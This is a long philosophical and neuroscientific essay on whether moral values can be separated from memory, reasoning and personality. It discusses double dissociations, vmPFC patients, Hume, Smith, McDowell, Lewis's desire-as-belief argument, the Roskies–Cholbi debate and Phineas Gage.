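# Whether moral values can be separated from the rest of a person's mind

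## What would it mean to separate moral values from the rest of a mind?

Some people keep their memory and intelligence after a brain injury but lose the restraint that used to stop them from cheating, stealing or hurting people. Others lose nearly all memory of their own lives but remain as considerate as they were before.

Neurologists, psychologists and philosophers have drawn on both kinds of patient to ask whether moral values are a separable part of the mind, or whether they depend so heavily on memory, reasoning, emotion and personality that nothing could remove or copy them alone. Philosophers have long discussed this question, usually by asking whether someone could understand right and wrong perfectly well and not care. Brain science later provided evidence. The question now also has practical importance, because some researchers hope to build computer models of individual human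 brains, and the early ones would almost certainly be imperfect. Whether an imperfect copy of a decent person would still be decent depends on how values are connected to the rest of the mind.

### Values, judgment, motivation, restraint, personality

"Values" here means what a person cares about for its own sake and weighs when choosing, including the welfare of other people. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible, whether or not the person acts on it. Moral motivation is being moved to act by such a verdict or by concern for someone. Moral restraint is holding back from an act because it is wrong or would hurt someone. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) distinguishes an inhibitive side of morality, the power to refrain from inhumane acts, from a proactive side, the power to do humane ones, so a person who never harms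 anyone may also never help. Personality is the broadest of these terms. Noba's textbook chapter *Personality Traits* describes traits as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that hold across situations and over time, such as being sociable.

Suppose a driver dents a parked car when no one else is around. Ordinarily the driver cares about the owner's loss, judges that it would be wrong to drive off, feels motivated to leave a note and resists the temptation to slip away. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Judgment fails when a driver who cares about the owner reasons badly, decides that insurance will pay for everything and drives off with a clear conscience. Motivation fails when a severely depressed driver sees that a note is called for but can't summon the will to write it. Restraint fails when a driver starts looking for a pen, then drives off to avoid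 being late and feels bad about it all day. The value itself is missing when a driver doesn't care about the owner's loss but leaves a note because there is a camera on the wall, even though the driver's judgment and conduct both look right. Personality can also change without affecting what the driver does, so a once cheerful person who has become sour and solitary over the past year may still leave the note.

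The missing value is the hardest of these to detect from outside because, as the camera example shows, good conduct has many possible causes, and so does bad conduct. Bandura argued that people with the same moral standards behave differently in different circumstances because they can switch off self-reproach by redescribing an act, passing responsibility to superiors or belittling the victim. On his account, armies turn ordinary people into fighters by recasting the killing as justified, without changing their personalities or moral standards. So when a patient starts to behave badly, that alone doesn't show a loss of values.

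There is some evidence that these capacities also vary independently in healthy people. The American psychologist James Rest divided moral conduct into sensitivity (noticing that there is a moral problem), reasoning, motivation and implementation. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested this division on the records of 385 dental students who had taken an ethics curriculum. Correlations between the measures ranged from −0.08 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two scores rise and fall together. Students who reasoned well were not much more likely to handle the practical cases well. These low correlations are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because noisy tests also produce them, and the original raters of the sensitivity test disagreed so much that the researchers had 120 of the portfolios scored again. Professional students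 also tend to get similar scores on such measures, which lowers correlations further.

### Four claims that go under one name

Someone who calls values "separable" may mean any of the following.

1. Conceptual independence: no set of beliefs about the world settles what a person cares about.
2. Localisation: values sit in one place in the brain.
3. Selective loss: a person can lose values and keep everything else.
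4. Selective copying: someone could copy the rest of a mind without its values, or the values without the rest.

Conceptual independence is closely related to the Humean view of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, which holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act without a desire or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as probably still the dominant view, though a number of prominent philosophers reject it. Two people could agree on every fact about the dented car, including the cost of the repair, and differ in whether they mind. But this doesn't show that the brain keeps values and beliefs separate. The words and tune of a song are independent in this way, since either could be paired with another, yet a record holds both in a single groove, so a scratch can't remove the words and leave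 the tune.

An ability located in one brain region might still not be lost on its own, because that region may do other jobs too. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces this point to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 asked two things about any ability: whether it depends on one area and no other, and whether that area serves only that ability. If values depended entirely on one region that was also needed for choosing food, no injury there could remove only the values. Selective loss also does not show that values are located in one region, since a change in brain chemistry or a break in the connection between two healthy regions might cause it.

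Selective loss entails conceptual independence in at least one direction. If someone has really lost all concern for others and kept every belief, then belief without concern is possible. Whether concern is possible without belief remains open, and it is hard to see how anyone could care about other people with no idea of what a person is.

The relation between loss and copying is also lopsided. If an injury could remove a woman's values and leave everything else in place, then an accurate enough copy of her injured brain would reproduce the rest of her mind without her values. But this wouldn't show that her values could be copied without the rest of her mind. Like a car's brakes, values might be removable from a working mind but useless outside one.

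### What a dissociation licenses

Nearly all the medical evidence consists of dissociations that show selective loss. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. This shows little on its own, because the impaired task may just be harder. Davies gives an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. If a patient can still read common words but can no longer read rare ones, that is no reason to believe there are two reading systems.

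A double dissociation adds another patient with the opposite pattern, which makes the results harder to explain by task difficulty alone. The classic example comes from memory research. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient H.M. fitted this theory. He could not retain new events after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits in order. Then Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a man with a head injury who could repeat only the first of two digits but had normal long-term learning. This conflicted with the theory, and opinion shifted toward a model with more than one route into long-term memory.

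Shallice later added the condition that each patient must do better than the other patient on one of the tasks, as well as doing better on one task than on the other. Without this condition, mild and severe damage to a single system can produce the same pattern, if performance on one task survives mild damage but drops sharply when the damage is severe. Davies argues that even a double dissociation that meets this condition never proves that there are separate mechanisms, but supports them through inference to the best explanation, which is common throughout science.

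A double dissociation can suggest two separate systems where there is only one. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) gives the example of two people, one allergic to prawns but not peanuts, the other to peanuts but not prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer two digestive systems, but the actual difference is a small chemical detail within one system. Similarly, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically lesioning a simple electrical system of known design, and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its real modules.

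### A mind with no moral part

The same thing can happen with moral verdicts. In the two best-known test dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five workers. In one version, pulling a lever diverts it onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a bystander into its path. May, Workman and colleagues report in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the bystander. Researchers call approval of the sacrifice a utilitarian response and refusal a deontological one, after two families of ethical theory, but neither answer shows that a person holds the theory.

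Now imagine a mind with three general-purpose components: stored knowledge (K), valuation (V), which gives things their felt weight, and imagination (I), which builds scenes of what would happen. Each has strength 1 when healthy. Two pulls compete, and the larger wins:

pull of the rescue = 10 × K × V × I²

pull against the harm = h × K × V² × I

The numbers are invented, with h set at 12 for pushing and 8 for the lever. Valuation counts twice in the pull against harm, on the assumption that recoil from killing depends heavily on feeling. Imagination counts twice in the rescue, because the rescue comes later in the chain of events.

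| State of the mind | Pull of the rescue | Pull against pushing | Pull against the lever | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 12 | 8 | Refuses to push, accepts the lever |
| Knowledge halved | 5 | 6 | 4 | Refuses to push, accepts the lever |
| Valuation halved | 5 | 3 | 2 | Accepts both |
| Imagination halved | 2.5 | 6 | 4 | Refuses both |

Damage to valuation and damage to imagination move the verdicts in opposite directions. This is a textbook double dissociation, and it passes Shallice's stricter test, because only the patient with poor imagination answers the push case as healthy people do, and only the patient with poor valuation answers the lever case as they do. An observer who saw only the verdicts might conclude that one patient had lost a rule against killing and the other had lost a concern for the greater number, and might propose a module for each. But the model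 has no such modules, and all three of its components contribute to every verdict, just as they would to the choice of a holiday. In the knowledge row, half the knowledge is gone but no verdict has changed, so an unchanged verdict does not show that the damaged component had no part in it.

The squares build this result in, so the example shows only that such a mind is possible. Davies describes the same structure in general terms, with two modules that both serve two tasks but matter to them unequally. Something like the valuation row occurs in real patients. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* notes that people with damage to a frontal region involved in valuing are more likely than others to endorse harming one person to benefit more people. Tests outside morality can distinguish this mind from one with true moral modules, because weak valuation should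 also disturb choices between meals or jobs.

### How damaged brains mislead

All such reasoning assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before, but brains and people adapt. Chater imagines someone with an injured right hand, who can no longer write on a blackboard but picks fruit with the left, and someone with injured legs, who writes sitting down but cannot pick fruit. The double dissociation reflects which task each person can still do another way. Similarly, a patient who no longer feels anything about cruelty might get through an interview about morality by reciting rules learned long ago.

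Published cases are also a selected sample, because clinicians write up sudden, dramatic changes in character and rarely report slight ones. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticises the practice of treating one rare, clean dissociation as evidence of how every mind works, and of explaining its rarity by the small chance that a lesion damages one module and spares its neighbours. This practice assumes that people's minds were organised alike before injury, but a patient may show a striking dissociation because their brain was already unusual.

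Unequal task difficulty is probably the most serious problem for research on morality. Davies quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, who found that destroying more than 15 per cent of rats' cortex seriously disturbed their running of a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50 per cent. A questionnaire about right and wrong is easier than a quarrel at work because, unlike the quarrel, it lists the options, states what is at stake and allows time to think. A patient who does well on the questionnaire but badly at work may have a modest weakness in making decisions of any kind.

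### The parts of the brain that matter here

The region that comes up most often is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, review evidence that its activity tracks the worth of things as different as snacks, money and artworks on a common scale. They set out two hypotheses about social choices, one in which the same neurons weigh social and non-social options, and another in which a distinct population of neurons handles the social ones. If the same neurons do both, damage to them would be unlikely to remove moral concern without affecting a person's other preferences. May and colleagues lean toward this view, judging that patients with vmPFC damage have trouble with decisions in general and no distinctively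 moral deficit.

The amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the brain, helps assess whether something matters, such as whether it is a threat, and so contributes to learning. The hippocampus lies next to it, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. People need it to form memories of events, and it also helps them picture scenes they have never witnessed. The anterior temporal lobe, at the front of the same lobe, supports knowledge of meanings. *The Cortico-Limbo-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits* describes a bundle of nerve fibres, the uncinate fasciculus, that connects the anterior temporal lobe to the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex and carries signals in both directions. Anatomists traditionally credit this tract with letting memory inform decisions, according to *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture*. Cutting it could leave the regions at both ends healthy but disconnected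 from each other.

A whole brain emulation is a proposed computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works and behaves. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at a chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may catch the writer's style and opinions, but will probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, and they measure accuracy separately. A model could therefore count as whole while lacking every neuron in the vmPFC, the amygdala and the hippocampus. When the report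 was written, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged finely enough to trace its connections was about one cubic millimetre.

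## Can someone fully understand morality and not be moved by it?

Many people find it obvious that someone could know all about right and wrong and not care. Some philosophers disagree. They argue that anyone who doesn't care has failed to understand something, much as someone who has never found anything funny probably doesn't know what a joke is. The dispute goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and until recently few people expected evidence from patients with brain damage to be relevant to it.

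### Hume on belief and desire

David Hume denied that any two distinct things are necessarily connected, however regularly one follows the other. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) describes how he applied this principle to beliefs and desires. He thought that even in a perfectly rational person, no belief requires a corresponding desire and no desire requires a corresponding belief. Any stock of knowledge could therefore be combined with any set of aims. Hume's extreme example was a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger. He didn't recommend this preference, but he thought it involved no mistake in reasoning.

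Hume also called reason the slave of the passions. "Passion" suggests strong feeling, but some of Hume's passions are calm. In *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published in 1996), the philosopher David Lewis therefore replaces "passion" with "desire" and takes "reason" to mean whatever regulates belief. On this reading, people act to satisfy their desires and use their beliefs to work out how.

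Much of the appeal of separating beliefs from desires comes from the different ways they go wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If butter is on the list and the man picks up margarine, he has made a mistake and should go back to the shelf. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has picked up margarine, the mistake is in the notebook. Beliefs are like the notebook because people correct them to fit the world, while desires are like the list because people try to change the world to fit them. A single state that was both a belief and a desire would be strange, since it isn't clear whether a person should change the state or the world when the two didn't match.

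The obvious objection is that people sometimes act on a belief against everything they want. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, describes a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. A member of the department reluctantly votes for Meane, believing that this would be the good outcome. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. The member's wish to have Neiss as a colleague comes with enthusiasm. The wish to hire the best candidate comes with none, but it is still a desire.

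This answer is a little too convenient, because if whatever moves a person counts as a desire, nothing could ever refute Hume. But it is still a useful warning for anyone studying patients, because if cold desires exist, a person who no longer feels anything about other people's troubles may still want to help them.

### Smith's practicality requirement

Hume thought that moral approval was a feeling, so anyone who judged an act wrong already had some motive not to do it. Many later philosophers have wanted to treat moral judgments as more like beliefs, because people argue about them, look for evidence and change their minds. Michael Smith describes the problem this creates in *The Moral Problem* (1994). If moral judgments are beliefs, and beliefs never produce desires, then moral judgments should not motivate people, yet they ordinarily seem to.

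Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists deny this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, strong internalists think the motivation is always present, even when something like self-interest overrides it. On this view, a driver who dents a parked car and sincerely judges that it would be wrong to leave without a note must feel some motivation to write one, even while driving away.

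Smith defends a weaker principle, which he calls the practicality requirement. It holds that someone who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. It allows for the severely depressed driver who sees what to do but can't find the motivation to do it.

Smith's main argument concerns people who change their minds. Suppose a decent person plans to vote for a libertarian party but is persuaded that it would be right to vote for the social democrats. Ordinarily the old motive fades and a new one replaces it. An internalist can explain this easily, because on that view a new moral judgment brings a new motive. An externalist has to explain the new motive by adding a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love. In his view, someone who cared only about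 doing the right thing, whatever that turned out to be, would have made a fetish of morality. But a person can surely have both kinds of concern. A parent who loves a child may also want to do right by the child, and that second desire helps when the parent isn't feeling much love.

Smith's view leaves some room for separating moral judgment from motivation, because he remains a Humean about belief and desire. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, quote him as allowing that reason may require certain beliefs and desires to occur together, even though they are distinct. If an injury removed a woman's motives but left her moral judgments in place, she would be irrational by Smith's standard, but her condition would still be possible.

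He is more doubtful about someone who has never cared. He compares such a person to someone blind from birth who learns to name colours correctly with the help of a machine. Even after many correct answers, it isn't obvious that the blind person has mastered the word "red". By the same reasoning, a lifelong amoralist's fluent talk of right and wrong doesn't settle whether they are making moral judgments.

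### What McDowell's kind person sees

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) rejects the idea, shared by Hume and Smith, that what a good person knows can be listed separately from what the person wants. Suppose two people are getting ready for a party when a mutual friend calls, sounding miserable. Both notice the misery, but one stays on the phone and the other goes out. A Humean would say that only the one who stayed had a strong enough desire to help. McDowell would say that the one who stayed saw something the other missed or only half saw, namely that the friend's misery was a reason to stay. In his view, a fully kind person doesn't weigh the party against the friend's need, because the party stops counting at all while the friend needs company. Concern is part of how the kind person sees the situation, so removing it would change what the person sees.

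McDowell's argument depends on the claim that no rule fully captures what a kind person cares about. If the kind person's concern were a separate desire, we should be able to say what it is a desire for. "To comfort friends in distress" won't do, because some friends want to be left alone, and comforting one friend may mean being unfair to another. Each revised rule has new exceptions, and kind people generally recognise them without having a longer rule to consult. McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that even continuing a series of numbers depends on a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, which no written instruction fully supplies. In a later paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell suggests that an outsider with no feel for a community's moral concerns might be unable to predict which new acts its members would praise, because those acts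 might have nothing else in common.

We can readily grant that nobody can write down the rules of kindness, but McDowell's conclusion does not clearly follow. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face either, and a border guard can recognise a traveller without caring about him. Confidence tricksters are a worse problem for him, since a good one notices loneliness sooner than most kind people do. McDowell can answer that the trickster doesn't see loneliness as a reason to be gentle. That is true, but a Humean would describe this as the trickster having no desire to be gentle.

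Temptation raises a similar difficulty. Many people who go to the party would insist that they saw perfectly well what they ought to do. McDowell replies that a competing desire clouds their appreciation of it. But if every failure to act is proof of clouded appreciation, no one could produce a counterexample, which was also the problem with Lewis's cold desires.

McDowell's view implies that someone who loses all concern for others must also lose some ability to tell what is kind or cruel, especially in unfamiliar cases where old habits don't help. A Humean can accept that this often happens, because people tend not to notice what they don't care about, but has no reason to think it must happen. A patient who cared about nobody and had poor moral perception would therefore fit both views. McDowell would find it very hard to explain a patient who cared about nobody but still recognised unkindness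 in every unfamiliar case.

### Wisdom and the virtues

The idea that moral knowledge and good character go together is much older. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill in reaching any goal, good or bad. Practical wisdom also requires good goals, so a villain can't have it. He thought that virtue requires practical wisdom in turn, and compared someone with generous impulses but no judgment to a powerful body without sight, which falls harder because of its strength. Since practical wisdom is a single thing, he concluded that whoever has it has all the virtues.

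An example shows the appeal of this claim, usually called the unity of the virtues. A teacher wants to be kind to a struggling pupil and considers raising the pupil's mark. Whether that would really be kind depends partly on whether it would cheat the rest of the class, so the teacher needs a sense of fairness to exercise kindness well. McDowell also accepts the claim, and treats the names of the virtues as labels for different aspects of one sensitivity.

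Some people are brave but selfish, or honest but tactless, which counts against the thesis that having one virtue requires having them all. Aristotle would call a selfish person's bravery a natural virtue, which children and animals can also have, and would count only courage guided by wisdom as full virtue. This defends the thesis, but may make it true only of people who are nearly perfect. Ordinary people have the virtues in part, and may easily have one partial virtue without another. Still, the thesis suggests that damage to one virtue will usually affect others. A person who lost all kindness would probably also become a worse judge of fairness, at least where fairness depends on knowing how much something hurts.

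Aristotle compared people who say the right thing but do the wrong one to drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles, and to beginners who can string together the phrases of a science they don't yet understand. Modern philosophers make the same suggestion when they say that someone uses "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, meaning only what other people call wrong.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

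A more modest way to oppose Hume than McDowell's is to treat belief and desire as separate states but tie the strength of one to the strength of the other. Perhaps rational people want things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. Lewis tried to prove this impossible.

Let C(A) be how confident a person is that A is true, and V(A) how much the person wants A to be true, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let A° be the claim that A is good, and C(A° | A) the person's confidence in A° assuming A is true. The simpler version of the argument, from 1996, runs as follows.

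1. Suppose that V(A) = C(A°) for every rational person and every A. Lewis calls this Desire-as-Belief.
2. When a rational person learns that A is true, their confidence in A° becomes C(A° | A). By step 1, the value they put on A becomes the same number.
3. Merely learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person values A. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance.
4. So C(A° | A) = C(A°). In other words, A and A° are independent, and learning one leaves confidence in the other where it was.
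5. Step 1 is meant to hold at all times, so A and A° must stay independent whatever the person learns. But ordinary learning can destroy their independence.

In the vote example, let A be the claim that Meane gets the job. Suppose a member of the department gives probability 1/2 to A and 1/2 to the claim that A would be a good thing, and treats the two claims as independent. Then a colleague who knows the result and has studied the applications reveals only that at least one of the claims is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false, which was one of four equally likely possibilities, so each of the other three now has probability 1/3.

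| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or A is good" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Confidence that A is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Confidence that A is good, given A** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

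By step 1, the voter should now want Meane to get the job to degree 2/3. But on learning that Meane has got it, the voter's confidence that this is good would drop to 1/2, and the desire would drop with it, which contradicts step 3. Loosening the equality doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit point out that confidence that an outcome is good can move far from confidence that it is good given that it happens, so even a rough match between desire and belief will fail. If the voter had started with independent confidences of 1/100 that Meane would get the job and that this would be good, the same news would raise the confidence that it would be good to just over 1/2, while the confidence that it would be good given that Meane gets the job would stay at 1/100.

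Lewis concluded that we should give up Desire-as-Belief rather than the standard rule for learning from evidence. Critics have proposed several other ways to resolve the conflict between the two.

Huw Price proposed in 1989 that desire should match a conditional credence, V(A) = C(A° | A). In the table this stays at 1/2 throughout, because learning A can't change a credence that is already conditional on A. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thought Price's formula amounted to wanting A to the degree that A makes something objectively good likely. On that reading, any two rational people with the same starting beliefs and evidence would have to want the same things. Lewis had no proof against this view and seems simply to have found it incredible. Campbell replies that each person might use a different standard of goodness. He also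 argues that Desire-as-Belief, properly understood, already makes "A is good" a disguised conditional claim about what would follow if A were true. If so, it shouldn't appear in the table as a separate fact.

Bradley and Stefánsson dispute step 3. In the decision theory Lewis was using, V measures roughly how welcome some news would be. Someone who is already almost sure of surviving the day will not be thrilled to hear that they will, and something known for certain is no longer news. So learning that A is true does change its value in the relevant sense. Lewis had defended step 3 by imagining situations described so completely that the description includes what is good in them, which would leave nothing for later opinions to change. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a description would have to include a verdict on itself. They explain that Bradley and List, in *Desire-as-belief revisited*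 (2008), constructed a model without such descriptions, in which claims about goodness apply only to plain facts.

The original equation still fails because of a simpler objection from Bradley and Stefánsson. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. Anyone watching would be almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by step 1 the desire to save her is close to 1. But saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, so the desire to save both would require a confidence close to 2, and confidence can't exceed 1.

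The example shows that goodness has to come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already proposed that people should want a thing as much as the goodness they expect from it. If saving one friend is worth 10 and saving both is worth 20, a person who is sure of this will want to save both twice as much as they want to save one, without needing an impossible level of confidence. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should all accept this formula, though they will still disagree about where the 10 and the 20 come from, since Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good an outcome is. But in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that Broome's proposal is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson can keep it consistent only by letting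 the levels of goodness change as a person learns.

Hájek and Pettit use a similar shift to avoid Lewis's original result. If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", then the sentence makes a different claim when a different person says it, or when the same person says it after a change of mind. Lewis's proof assumes that A°, the proposition that A is good, stays the same as a person's confidence changes. If A° can change too, desire and belief may continue to match. But then two people who differ about whether something is good no longer contradict each other, since each is reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume that their minds work alike can still treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. They also admit that Hume might not have objected, since he wanted to separate desires from beliefs about the rest of the world, and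 a belief about what one approves of is not that kind of belief.

Changing the decision theory is a less promising reply to Lewis's argument. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, examines the suggestion that the argument fails if desire depends on what an act would bring about rather than on what it would be evidence for, and finds that this change does not easily avoid the argument.

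Lewis's result therefore rules out rather little. If step 3 is sound, no rational person who learns in the standard way can have desires that always equal their confidence in fixed claims about goodness. Some beliefs might still rationally require some desires in a less exact way. The result doesn't affect McDowell's view, since he never proposed measuring concern by confidence in a proposition. The argument also concerns only ideally rational agents. As Bradley and Stefánsson remark, decision theory isn't needed to show that ordinary people's desires don't track their beliefs about the good.

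### Roskies's patients

Adina Roskies (2003) argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* that internalists must either state their view so weakly that it is uninteresting or make a substantive claim that evidence can show to be false. Smith's requirement risks being too weak. If "practically irrational" just means failing to be motivated by one's own judgments, no possible person could violate the requirement. The substantive claim is that anyone who believes an act is right has some motivation to do it. Roskies called patients who had suffered vmPFC damage as adults "walking counterexamples" to this claim, because they could answer moral questions much as other people do but behaved badly in their own lives.

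Roskies's argument depends on two premises, that patients with ventromedial frontal damage really hold the moral beliefs they express and that those beliefs don't move them. Michael Cholbi disputed the first premise in 2006, and Roskies replied point by point the same year in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*.

Cholbi suggested that the patients reason well about morality without believing any of it, as an atheist can work out what follows from a religious doctrine. They might accept that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, and have no view about slavery. Roskies replied that this can't explain how they answer a direct question. To conclude that selling human beings is wrong, they need to accept that slavery is wrong as well as the conditional. Cholbi could call this acceptance a supposition and not a belief. But the patients presumably had ordinary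 moral beliefs before they were injured, so he would have to explain how the damage turned those beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

Cholbi also argued that actions are as much evidence of belief as words are, and that the patients don't act like people who believe what they say. Roskies thought this begged the question. If believing that an act is right requires being motivated to do it, Cholbi has assumed internalism. If the belief only usually comes with motivation, there will be exceptions, and the patients may be among them. There must be some exceptions, because people act against their own beliefs every day.

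Cholbi's most unusual argument was that the patients are poor judges of other minds and may therefore be poor judges of their own. Roskies pointed out that they pass the standard test of whether someone understands that another person can believe something false. They do badly on tasks that also require judging how a remark would make someone feel, but that is a problem with emotion and doesn't show that they misreport their own beliefs. She added that much of the evidence for their emotional problems comes from self-reports, so a critic can't easily rely on those while dismissing what the patients say about morality.

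Her own explanation is that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Damage in adulthood breaks a pathway from moral thinking to the systems for emotion and motivation. She compares these patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who are still thought to believe the old memories they keep. On this account, moral beliefs usually motivate people because of how human brains are wired, so brain damage can remove the motivation and leave the beliefs.

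Roskies has the much stronger case in this exchange. The objections from Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine are more serious. They defend internalism only for sincere first-person, present-tense judgments, such as "I ought to stop this now". Hardly any internalist thinks that believing people in general should keep their promises must move anyone to act. As May and colleagues note, citing Kennett and Fine, the patients usually give normal answers about hypothetical choices but struggle to decide what to do themselves. A patient may know that it is rude to talk about gory injuries at dinner but be unable to tell whether this rules out a very funny story about a hiking accident. If the patient tells the story anyway, it isn't clear that they ever judged it wrong to tell it.

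Kennett and Fine also raise the possibility that patients are using moral words in inverted commas. Roskies can partly answer this with her reply to Cholbi's related worry about the pressure of being tested. The patients behave inappropriately during experiments as well as outside them, and people anxious to look respectable would watch their conduct as well as their answers. So the patients are probably not putting on a show, though they could still be reciting old lessons, like Aristotle's drunks.

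Her model offers at least the start of an answer to the first-person point. If the patients keep their moral beliefs and their ability to reason, they can get from "nobody should cheat a friend" to "I should not cheat this friend" by adding facts they already know. That seems right in a simple case. The hiking story is harder because the difficulty lies in seeing that the general rule applies, and McDowell would say that seeing this depends on concern. Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, maintain that neither Roskies's evidence nor the other data they considered undermines internalism. That seems fair as far as it goes, since answers to hypothetical questions can't show what a patient thinks at the moment of misbehaving.

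The second premise is also uncertain. Internalists require only some motivation, and bad conduct doesn't prove that there was none. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, disputes Roskies's reading of the evidence and points to the patients' desires for greater and more immediate rewards. A man who gambles away the rent may feel some reluctance that is easily outweighed by the prospect of winning. To show that he felt none, researchers would have to measure his motivation while he gambled.

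Some of the dispute may be about words. If someone cuts the wire between a smoke detector and its bell, one person will say that the alarm still works but can't ring, and another that it is no longer an alarm. Kumar (2020), in *Psychopathy and internalism*, proposes to avoid such stalemates by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, something whose nature researchers discover, as they did with water. By the criterion he favours, people with psychopathy have an impaired capacity for moral judgment, rather than one that is fully present or fully absent. The same could be true of some patients with vmPFC damage, in which case neither group would be a clear example for either side.

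Even if Roskies is right, that would not show that her patients had lost their values. May and colleagues report that the patients have weaker emotional responses across a wide range of decisions, including where to eat and how to win points in a card game. A person can struggle to choose a restaurant and still care about dinner. Similarly, the patients may still care about other people but have trouble acting on any of their concerns.

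### Possible minds and human ones

Philosophers on both sides of these disputes sometimes fail to distinguish what is conceivable from what people are like. A debate about memory shows the difference. Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argued in 2010 that moral agency depends on the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* replies that at least some people who lack this ability seem able to make moral judgments. In *Autonoesis and Moral Agency* (2019), Gerrans and Kennett quote a further objection, that one can conceive of an agent who acts on principle without any such experiences. If people need these experiences, according to the objection, this may only be a fact about human nature. Gerrans and Kennett reply that they would be happy to have made a claim about human nature.

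What an injury can do to a person's moral values depends on human nature. Even if Hume's principle is correct, it describes only which minds are possible, and human beings may learn what cruelty is partly by being bothered by it. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, argues from recent research that human beings use one general capacity for judgment for morality and for other subjects, so nobody could lose moral judgment alone. Hume's argument can't refute this claim, because it is about how brains are organised. McDowell's argument would fail if a patient had clearly stopped caring about anyone but could still tell, across many unfamiliar cases, exactly what a kind person would do.

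## Can an injury remove moral restraint and spare reasoning and memory?

Phineas Gage is the usual first example of someone whose character changed after a brain injury while his intellect survived. According to the article *Phineas Gage*, he was a 25-year-old railway construction foreman in Vermont when a premature blast in September 1848 drove a 43-inch iron rod under his left cheekbone and through his left frontal lobe. He lived until 1860. Friends said he was "no longer Gage", and his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that he became "fitful" and "irreverent", swore coarsely, showed little respect for the people around him and resented advice that conflicted with what he wanted.

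Harlow published that description in 1868, twenty years after the accident, and Barker (1995), in *Phineas among the phrenologists*, asks why he waited so long. May and colleagues note that little reliable evidence corroborates the details. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) point out in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* that nobody ever made a detailed psychological assessment of Gage. Harlow noted that two weeks after the accident Gage recognised his mother and uncle and remembered several visitors, which suggests that his memory survived, but McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, warn that subtler memory problems could have gone unnoticed. Even if Harlow's description of a rude and headstrong man is accurate, such a man can still care whether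 other people suffer.

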